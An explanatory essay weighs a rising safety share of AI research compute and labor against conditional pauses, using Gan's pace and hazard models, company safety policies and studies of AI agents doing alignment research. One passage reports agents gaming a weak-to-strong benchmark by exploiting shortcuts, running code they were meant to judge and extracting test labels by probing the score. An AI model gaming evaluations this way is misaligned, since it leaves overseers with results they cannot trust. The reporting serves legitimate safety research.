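# Raising the safety share of AI research labor as an alternative to conditional pauses

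## What are a rising safety share and a conditional pause?

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs. Many people in the field expect this to speed up AI progress and worry that it will leave less time to check whether each new system is safe. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" such automated development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

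One way for a developer to pace AI development is to raise its *safety share*, the fraction of its research labor or computing power that goes to making AI systems safer. Another is to promise a *conditional pause*, which means halting training or deployment if a model crosses a stated danger threshold while the required safeguards are missing. A rising safety share gradually shifts the aims of research without stopping it, while a conditional pause changes nothing until those conditions are met and then stops some of the work. The rising share looks less disruptive, which raises the question of whether it could replace the pause.

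### Why a share of AI workers differs from a share of compute

*Automated research labor* is research done by AI systems, mostly agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Running the agents takes compute (specialized chips, and the data centers and electricity that run them), and their experiments take more. For example, an agent testing a new training method has to train a model, which can take far more compute than the agent's own reasoning.

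"Half of our AI workers do safety" and "half of our compute goes to safety" are different promises. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents and 100 units of research compute, of which 20 run the agents and 80 go to experiments. At first, 100 agents work on safety, with 8 units for their experiments. The developer then moves 400 more agents to safety without changing the experiment budgets, so half of the agents work on safety with only a tenth of the experiment compute.

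| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of labor | 10% | 50% |
| Compute that runs safety agents | 2 units | 10 units |
| Compute for safety experiments | 8 units | 8 units |
| Safety share of research compute | 10% | 18% |
| Experiment compute per 100 safety agents | 8 units | 1.6 units |
| Experiment compute per 100 capability agents | 8 units | 14.4 units |

The developer can now truthfully say that half of its automated labor works on safety. But capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, still has all 72 units of its experiment budget. If research is limited mainly by experiments, capability research has hardly slowed, and the safety agents have too little experiment budget to test their ideas. Shifting the labor makes a large difference if research is limited by the supply of workers instead.

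The size of the safety share also depends on what it is a share of. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Gan calls this split *full speed*. Safety research gets 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute, which excludes the compute for serving customers. A company that wants to appear more committed to safety therefore has a reason to report the share of research compute.

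### How far research automation has gone

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total runtime was below the humans' working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of runtime, whether or not the agent does useful work.

OpenAI also says that it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI reports in the same release that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. It also calls compute a "gating factor" that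 may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In the table, moving agents alone does least when compute is the bottleneck.

Anthropic reports that its Claude models write more than 80 percent of its code. Human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the remaining slow steps of a process limit its overall speed when another step gets faster. The Decoder reported that Anthropic sees itself on a path where the efficiency gains continue and people keep control of direction.

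The companies reported these figures about themselves, and outsiders have criticized this kind of evidence before. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial speedup well before full automation.

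*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test of what agents can do. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credits and chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the people who wrote the original papers graded both of the agents' papers as clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

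Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and they had their own answer to the question in mind. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is best read as describing AI in mid-2026.

It fits OpenAI's own account fairly well, though. Agents do a lot of the engineering, and people still choose the problems and judge the answers. If that is right, a developer that reassigns agents to safety gets more safety *engineering*, but it gets better safety *research* only if some of its good human researchers move too. It is less clear whether this has sped up AI progress as a whole. IFP noted in August that Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent models on a new, higher trendline, while the independent institute Epoch AI saw no recent speedup.

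### The rising safety share

The idea of reserving a fixed part of a company's resources for safety is older than the current wave of automation. Gan traces it to 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. This means making AI that is far more capable than people pursue the goals its developers intend. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by 2023, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as that total grew. Had the total doubled every year, the pledged compute would have equaled 1.25 percent of it four years later.

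Bengio and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2024, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because this is a share, the amount would grow with the budget. But it is a share of money rather than research labor, and "ethical use" includes much that is unrelated to keeping control of powerful systems.

The most specific version so far is a *compute floor*, a required minimum fraction of compute for a named use. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, tentatively proposes that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. This is a tenfold cut from the 50 percent that capability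 research gets at full speed, so a safety floor may be stricter than the 25 percent figure suggests.

The safety floor would start low, at around 5 percent, and go up to something like 25 percent. What moves it up in this plan is confidence in the arrangement: regulators would adjust the rules until the reserved compute seemed to yield safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor. A *graduated* safety share in the stricter sense rises with capability itself. It needs a scale, and the one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, will do. Capability *F* is 0 at the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering. It is 1 when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The stretch between the two is the *takeoff period*, which the AI Futures Project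 puts at a year and a half at full speed. The simplest schedule for the safety share of compute, *s*, is then a straight line:

*s*(*F*) = *s*₀ + (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *F*

If the share rises linearly from 5 percent to 25 percent, it is 15 percent halfway up the scale. These numbers are illustrative, and a real schedule could put more of the increase early or late. Because total compute also grows, even a constant share provides more safety compute over time. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so after 18 months a constant 5 percent share provides eight times as much safety compute as at the start. If the share has risen to 25 percent by then, it provides forty times the starting amount.

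The AI Futures Project's criticism of its own proposal gives one reason to tie the safety share to capability. Holding capability research to a constant percentage of compute adds most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with the safety work.

A rising safety share also doesn't have to slow capability progress. Gan separates two sources for the extra safety compute. If it comes from compute that would have served customers, each new capability arrives on the same date as before, with more safety research done by then. If it comes from capability research, capability progress slows. So a promise to raise the safety share is incomplete until the developer says where the compute will come from.

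### The conditional pause

The conditional pause took shape in 2023, when METR publicly argued for what it called responsible scaling policies and the first companies published theirs. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He calls it an if-then commitment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations aren't ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both.

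Karnofsky's worked example is the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, but an AI model that could coach a novice through the process would greatly increase the number who could. The capability to watch for, which he calls a tripwire, is therefore the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success. He suggests a chance of more than 10 percent for someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

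It requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do this should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, such a developer would probably have to pause further development once warning signs appeared.

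A commitment like this needs a *trigger*, the observation that sets it off. Nobody can responsibly run the ideal test, in which novices try to build a weapon with and without the model's help, so evaluators mostly use easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions. A model that fails an easier test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't establish that it has it. Developers can leave a margin by acting when tests show that a model is close to the tripwire. Even so, Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability entirely.

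A rising safety share also requires measuring where a model stands on the scale. On the straight-line schedule above, an error of a tenth of the scale shifts the safety share of compute by two percentage points, while with a threshold the same error can determine whether a company halts.

Karnofsky defends the threshold by arguing that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the commitment. Those who expect the capability soon get safeguards, and those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing. He also acknowledges as a weakness that early voluntary commitments can include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying when a rival who ignores the rules is close to building more capable models.

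### What stops in a pause, and for how long

A developer can halt *training* of a more capable model, *internal use* of an existing model by its own staff and systems, or *release* to customers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development.

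Holding back a release keeps outsiders from getting dangerous help from a model, while stopping training limits what a thief could steal and addresses faults such as deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model at its "High" level. At "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard. In the version of its policy that METR compared, which it has since replaced, Anthropic promised to pause training of a model whose capabilities called for stronger security than the company had in place.

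Internal use matters most for automated research labor, because a company could keep a dangerous model from every customer and still have thousands of copies of it writing code for its successor. METR's list of common elements has no separate entry for halting internal use. Lawmakers and regulators have come closer to addressing it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review safeguards before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable.

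A halt can also cover one model while the company's other work continues. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security restrictions on Astra, its strongest model, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, chip use for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Use for other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop, so total use in those workloads hardly changed. This was a restriction and not a full pause, but a pause with the same narrow scope would also let a company shift chips to its other models.

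Neither policy requires stopping now or forever. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, regardless of test results. That was an *immediate* pause. A *permanent* pause would be a ban with no provision for ending it. A conditional pause begins when a trigger is reached and a required safeguard is missing, and it ends when the safeguard is finished. A rising safety share of compute has no such conditions. If the share reached 100 percent, capability research would stop, as it does in a pause, but a missing safeguard would not have caused the stop and finishing one would not end it. Safety research can also continue during a pause, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another of Gan's companion papers, assumes.

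IFP has proposed a policy that combines the trigger of a conditional pause with the response of a rising safety share. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and, once one was crossed, give companies incentives to move compute and talent to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

Whether a developer could offer a rising safety share in place of a conditional pause depends on three questions. Does spending a larger share of labor or compute on safety reduce the risk enough, given that the dangerous models keep running and improving? Is the share easier for companies and governments to adopt, and easier to keep once it becomes burdensome? Can a developer keep both commitments, or does making the milder one give it a reason to drop the other?

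## How much does moving research work to safety slow capability progress?

A larger safety share can delay capability progress by more than a year or not at all. The delay depends on whether the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers or from capability research, how large the cut is, and how fast the developer's total compute grows.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the most direct formal treatment in two working papers from November 2026, the one on compute allocation and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Neither has been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and takes responsibility for the content. The formulas for pace are short enough to check by hand. The key inputs, including the 18-month takeoff period, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered them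 as an example and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The results depend on those judgments and aren't forecasts.

### The pace equation

Gan models the speed of capability progress as

pace = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

*F* is capability on the 0-to-1 scale, *K* is the developer's total compute, and *x* is the share of that compute that goes to capability research, so capability research gets *xK*. The term *φ*(*F*) is the current model's research productivity, which represents AI speeding up AI research. In the baseline it rises tenfold over the takeoff period, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

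The exponent *ε* sets how strongly the pace of capability progress responds to research compute. At *ε* = 1, half the compute gives half the pace. The baseline is 0.5, a square root, so half the compute gives 71 percent of the pace. A value below 1 makes sense if a developer with less compute drops its least promising experiments first. Gan assumes the value of 0.5 and doesn't estimate it from data.

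To get from pace to dates, think of each capability level as costing a fixed amount of *research capacity*, which is (*xK*)^*ε* added up month by month. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so with *ε* = 0.5 the capacity available each month doubles every twelve. At full speed, the total after *T* months is proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1. For 18 months this comes to 1.83. A developer with a different constant research share finishes when it has collected the same total:

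√(*x* / 50%) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.83

If *x* falls from 50 to 25 percent, the square root is 0.71 and *T* is 22.1 months. So halving capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months, or 23 percent. The delay would be 7.5 months without compute growth, but the slowed developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later levels.

The table gives the delay for other research shares and values of *ε*. Gan reports the 4.1 and 12.0 figures, and the rest come from the same formula.

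| Capability research's share of compute | Delay if *ε* = 0.3 | Delay if *ε* = 0.5 | Delay if *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1 months | 3.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |
| 7.7% | 8.6 months | 12.0 months | 15.2 months |
| 5% | 11.0 months | 15.1 months | 18.9 months |

The formula for *T* doesn't include the productivity term *φ*, so for any developer whose full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research doesn't affect the delay from a constant safety share. It does affect the delay when the share changes during takeoff.

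The delays in the table depend heavily on how fast compute grows. Gan notes that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, which matches a doubling every six months, but calls this a fast case. Slower growth would make every delay longer.

### Where the safety compute comes from

If a developer at full speed raises its safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, the delay depends on where the 20 points come from. If they all come from compute that serves customers, capability research's share, *x*, stays at 50 percent and there is no delay, though the developer loses sales. If they all come from capability research, *x* falls to 30 percent and the takeoff period ends three months later.

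When capability research makes up 50 percent of AI research labor, each percentage point moved to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. In Gan's variants, the delay per point is 0.07 months if the takeoff period lasts only 9 months and 0.15 months if it lasts three years. The delay per point grows as capability research shrinks, because each point is then a larger fraction of what remains. Cutting capability research from 7.7 to 5 percent of labor adds more than a month of delay per point.

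The 50/5/45 split is also an assumption, and developers' real splits vary. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. Anthropic also estimated, from best-effort labels, that safety got about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. A developer with a larger research share loses less time per point, with a loss of 0.09 months at a 65 percent share.

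Raising the safety share gradually slows capability progress less than holding it at the final level from the start. Suppose the share rises in a straight line from 5 percent at the Automated Coder to 25 percent at the end of the scale, with all the added safety labor coming from capability research. The pace equation then gives a delay of a little under one month, which barely slows capability progress. The delay is three months if the share is 25 percent from the first day. The gradual schedule has less effect because the developer needs about three quarters of its total research capacity to cross the first half of the scale, where the models doing the research are weakest, and the schedule has barely cut capability research by then. This result depends on the assumed tenfold rise in research productivity.

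How a developer uses new compute can matter more than how it uses existing compute. If capability research keeps the amount of compute it had at the start and all growth goes to safety and customers, then by the pace equation the takeoff period would last almost 32 months, longer than if the developer cut the research share to 7.7 percent on the first day. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits among the possible designs but builds its own proposal on percentages.

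### Cutting capability research to 7.7 percent

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan simulates a version of the AI Futures Project's compute floors. Safety research gets 25 percent of compute, capability research falls from 50 to 7.7 percent, and customers get the rest. This lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. Gan chose 7.7 percent to make the delay exactly one year, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if US companies halted. The AI Futures Project's own example leaves capability research only 5 percent, for which the simulation's formula gives a delay of 15 months, longer than China would need to catch up.

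An 85 percent cut in capability research's share of compute, from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, makes the takeoff period only two thirds longer because the developer's total compute keeps growing. By month 16, the smaller share is as much compute as capability research had at the start, and by month 30 it is about five times as much. If compute didn't grow, the same cut would stretch the takeoff period to 46 months.

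Most of the extra time comes early. At full speed, the developer reaches the middle of the capability scale after 15 months and crosses the upper half in about three more. With a 7.7 percent research share, it reaches the middle after 26 months and crosses the upper half in a little under four. So about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the lower half, and less than one falls in the upper half, where the models are most capable. These figures quantify the AI Futures Project's complaint about its own floors.

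The AI Futures Project ran its proposals through its own forecasting model, using two team members' median assumptions. One proposal would let companies use AI models for AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the compute floors, the model projected faster progress under this rule at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The rule slows progress most if AI is speeding up research a lot, and hardly at all if it isn't. Nine months may be a fairly mild setting, because in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* the lag has to be 21 months before it uses up the same one-year lead.

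The effect of a limit also depends on when it starts. The AI Futures Project says that a limit imposed before the Automated Coder milestone delays that milestone but adds less time to the takeoff period that follows. Some of its members still favor aggressive pacing now, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause stops capability research, but if compute keeps growing in the meantime, the developer makes up some of the lost time afterward. Suppose it pauses for 12 months at the Automated Coder and then returns to a 50 percent research share. Its compute has quadrupled, so at any given capability level it does research twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. It then crosses the whole capability scale in about 11 months instead of 18, and the takeoff period ends only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause, according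 to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The pause delays the end date as much as holding capability research at about 21 percent throughout.

The first milestones after the pause arrive almost a year late, and the developer makes up the time gradually. A rival that needs a year to catch up could do so around then, even though the final delay is only five months.

A later pause leaves less room to catch up. Under the formula, the same 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff period by 10.6 months if it begins halfway up the scale. A conditional pause would probably come late, because dangerous capability triggers it. So the five-month figure, which is for a pause at the start, likely understates the delay from a conditional pause.

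The developer can also choose not to catch up. After a one-year pause at the start, it could give capability research 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. Because total compute has quadrupled, capability research would get the same amount each month as it would have had a year earlier without the pause. The developer would then follow its no-pause path exactly one year late, with 37.5 percent of its compute free for safety or customers. A pause therefore keeps its full delay only if a limit on capability research follows it. Without one, a pause at the start loses more than half of its delay by the end of the takeoff period.

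These results assume that the developer buys compute at the same rate whatever the rules are, which may not hold. A company that can't use its chips for research might buy fewer, which would weaken the catch-up, while a company with a cap on its research *share* might buy more to regain some speed. The assumption is reasonable in the short run, since Anthropic says that it secures most of its compute through multi-year commitments well before using it. The AI Futures Project worries more about long international agreements, which could leave a lot of compute outside capability research. It calls this "dry tinder" and warns of a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapses.

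A pause also doesn't stop all capability progress. If a company had to spend all of its compute on serving customers, it couldn't train frontier models, but the AI Futures Project points out that it might stockpile training data beforehand. The company's human researchers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply, and it could use these gains when training resumed.

### Labor and experiments as separate inputs

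The pace equation's only input is research compute. It doesn't separate the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs their experiments, and it leaves out human researchers. So it's of limited use for judging a promise to move *labor*.

In the earlier example, a developer has 1,000 agents and 100 units of research compute. If it moves 400 of its 900 capability agents to safety and leaves the experiment budgets alone, capability research has 82 units of compute instead of 90, which is a slowdown of about 5 percent under Gan's equation. But the true slowdown depends on what limits capability research. It is zero if only experiments do, and 44 percent if only labor does and progress is proportional to labor.

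OpenAI describes compute as a gating factor, which suggests the true figure is toward the low end, at least for that company. A higher figure would become more likely if the agents got much better at choosing experiments, because each agent would then get more out of the same amount of compute.

A constant *ε* also implies that research shrinks smoothly, which is doubtful for deep cuts. If a new frontier model needs one large training run, a developer with 5 or 7.7 percent of its compute for all capability research may have to delay the run until it has enough compute, or skip a generation. The floors would then slow progress more than the equation implies. This hardly matters for a cut of a few percentage points, because the developer can drop some small experiments and keep its main run.

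### Capability spillover

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. For instance, better methods for getting a model to follow instructions can make it more useful. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent safety floor would advance capability as much as an extra 5 percent of compute in capability research. Gan uses the same ratio in some scenarios, counting each point of safety compute as a fifth of a point of capability research. The ratio is a guess in both cases. Putting this ratio into the pace equation changes the end of an 18-month takeoff period as follows.

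| Change from the 50/5/45 split | No spillover | Spillover of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rises to 25%, compute comes from customers | no change | 0.4 months earlier |
| Safety rises to 25%, compute comes from capability research | 3.0 months later | 2.2 months later |
| AI Futures Project floors: 5% capability research, 25% safety, 70% customers | 15.1 months later | 10.3 months later |

Spillover cuts the delay from the floors by about a third, because the floors leave so little capability research that the spillover doubles it. If a developer instead gets the safety compute by serving fewer customers and leaves its capability research intact, its capability progress would speed up slightly, even as it truthfully reports a fivefold increase in safety compute.

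The spillover is hard to measure because most research is probably a mix of safety and capability work, and companies know far more about the mix than regulators do. The AI Futures Project would address this by making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. As a further precaution, the floor would start low enough to be acceptable even if all the safety compute went to capability research.

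A company that must publish everything won't want to use its best code and methods in its safety experiments, since they would leak. The strictest version of the rule would therefore limit the spillover partly by pushing safety researchers toward older and less relevant systems.

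## How much safety does the extra research buy?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Gan acknowledges this and builds the scenario from judgments and assumptions. In that scenario, a developer that raises its safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent learns 1.62 times as fast, and one that puts all its compute into safety learns only 2.74 times as fast. Experiments from 2026 show that AI agents can make quick progress on safety problems that come with a score. There is much less evidence that they can handle problems without a score, or that today's methods will work on stronger models.

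### Safety knowledge as a stock

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan measures danger as a *hazard*. This is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that lowers the hazard:

hazard = (hazard without safety knowledge) × e^(−*S*)

The stock *S* starts at 0 at the Automated Coder and is measured by its effect on the hazard. Each additional 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. The same factor applies to every later model, so what a developer learns in January still makes the model it trains in December less dangerous.

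Each month, the stock grows by

0.086 × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 5%)

Here *s* is the safety share of compute. The *learning multiplier*, *y*, is how fast the developer learns compared with how fast it would learn at full speed with a 5 percent share. If the share is 25 percent, *s* / 5% is 5, the square root of 5 is 2.24, and the multiplier is 1.62. The table applies the formula to other shares.

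| Safety share of compute | Learning multiplier | Later hazard removed per month | Months needed to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4.2% | 16.1 |
| 5% (full speed) | 1.00 | 8.3% | 8.0 |
| 15% | 1.37 | 11.1% | 5.9 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17.0% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% | 2.9 |

The multiplier rises slowly because half of the learning at full speed comes from studying deployed models, which needs no dedicated compute and happens at the same rate whatever the safety share. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so a developer has to quadruple the share to double that half.

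### Where the numbers come from

Gan labels both the 0.5 and the square root as illustrative, and other choices would change the answer a lot. If all learning needed dedicated compute and the square root stayed, a 25 percent share would speed up learning 2.24 times. If learning were then proportional to the share instead of its square root, it would speed up fivefold. A 25 percent share could therefore speed up learning anywhere from 1.6 to 5 times.

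The 0.086 figure is the *safety productivity*, which determines how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard. At the usual 5 percent share, a month removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan derived the productivity figure by working backward from two estimates by the AI Futures Project. The group put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff period, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

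Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which the safety share stays at 5 percent and compute stops growing. Solving for the productivity that takes the risk from 75 to 40 percent gives 8.3 percent a month. If the AI Futures Project had thought the regime would reduce the risk only to 60 percent, the same equation would give about 3.6 percent. So the productivity figure comes from a guess about how well a regulation would work. In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan varies other assumptions but refits the productivity to the same judgment each time, so those variations don't test that judgment.

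The formula also uses the share of compute, not the amount. A developer that keeps its safety share at 5 percent gains safety compute every month as its total grows, but in the baseline it still learns at the same monthly rate. This could be justified if safety problems get harder as fast as the resources for solving them grow. The same scenario treats capability research more favorably, because as the models improve, that research becomes ten times as productive.

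Gan also considers cases where safety research becomes more productive later on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, though it doesn't give regulators a number to rely on. If AI agents speed up safety research as much as capability research, the baseline is too pessimistic about the later months of takeoff. Recent experiments are relevant to this question, but none measures hazard.

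### Agents on problems with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given AI agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. It stands in for a problem people may face later, supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A small language model takes the place of the human supervisor. It judges which of two chatbot replies is better, making many mistakes, and a larger model then trains on those judgments. The score, called the *performance gap recovered*, is 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

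Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Both scores are from a held-out test of chat preferences, for one pair of small models.

The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, and these two were tuning known methods while the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used for tuning. The agents' score is therefore probably somewhat inflated.

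Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each math question was usually right, and told the larger model to choose it. Others ran the code they were supposed to have the model judge. Agents also worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they caught them and disqualified the entries.

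*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that the researchers deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has one objective measure of success. It says most alignment problems are much less neat.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a broader set of problems. The ten known faults it examines include deception, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and then see how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on three to five benchmarks.

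Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in math, general knowledge or instruction-following. They also kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. On all ten faults, the agents' top method improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result is partly luck because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, but they think it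 supports having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

Thirty runs that each began with one of the human proposals did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. For this kind of work, a developer could probably add a lot of safety labor without many more experienced researchers.

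Both studies come from Anthropic and its fellowship program, and they test the company's own models on work it would like to automate. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the results. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the setup mattered, using single runs on sycophancy, the complete setup closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Nobody knows how much a gain like that would lower the chance of losing control of a much stronger model.

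### Research without a score

Agents have done worse when people had to judge the research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the original researchers rejected both attempts. One question, how to control the personas a language model takes on, was close to safety research, and two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute helped set it and grade the result.

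The agents came up with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, called one such conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals. The graders did find some minor results interesting and were impressed by the agents' literature reviews.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink the experiments. When one lenient outside tool recommended accepting an early draft, they gave its opinion too much weight. If a developer moved more agents of this kind to open-ended safety questions, it would get more papers like these,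 and its researchers would have to spend time reading them.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving known metrics. This matters for comparing safety and capability research, because if capability progress consists mostly of improving known metrics, agents will speed it up first.

The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will reach a tenfold speedup from AI before safety research does. The author scored five areas of each on seven factors, combining personal ratings with those of three AI models. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21 on a ten-point scale where higher means easier to speed up.

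Capability research has its largest advantage in quality of feedback, one of the two most heavily weighted factors, where capability areas average 7.5 and safety areas 3.4. The other heavily weighted factor favors safety research, which the author thinks is limited more by a shortage of workers than by a shortage of compute. Safety areas average 8.1 on it and capability areas 4.5. If the author is right, moving agents to safety without moving much experiment compute would help safety research more than it would slow capability research. The author spent about a week on the forecast and describes the model as highly uncertain, so it is best read as structured opinion.

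In the comments, one reader argued that feedback on capability research will get worse. The reader's reasoning was that once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, developers will have to test them on tasks at least that long to measure an improvement, while many safety questions will still allow short tests. The author was willing to defer on the length of tasks but still gave feedback quality as the main reason for the forecast.

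Chen and colleagues think the harder safety failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. The methods in their study took half an hour each to train, so agents could try hundreds. Longer experiments would slow that search and use more compute, so devoting a share of labor to safety would be less useful on its own.

### Why more labor may not mean more safety

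In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he thinks automating safety research has a real chance of success and that developers should try very hard to make it work. Of the ways it could fail, he worries most about evaluation. If people can't tell good research from bad, they can't train agents to do it well or know whether to rely on the results.

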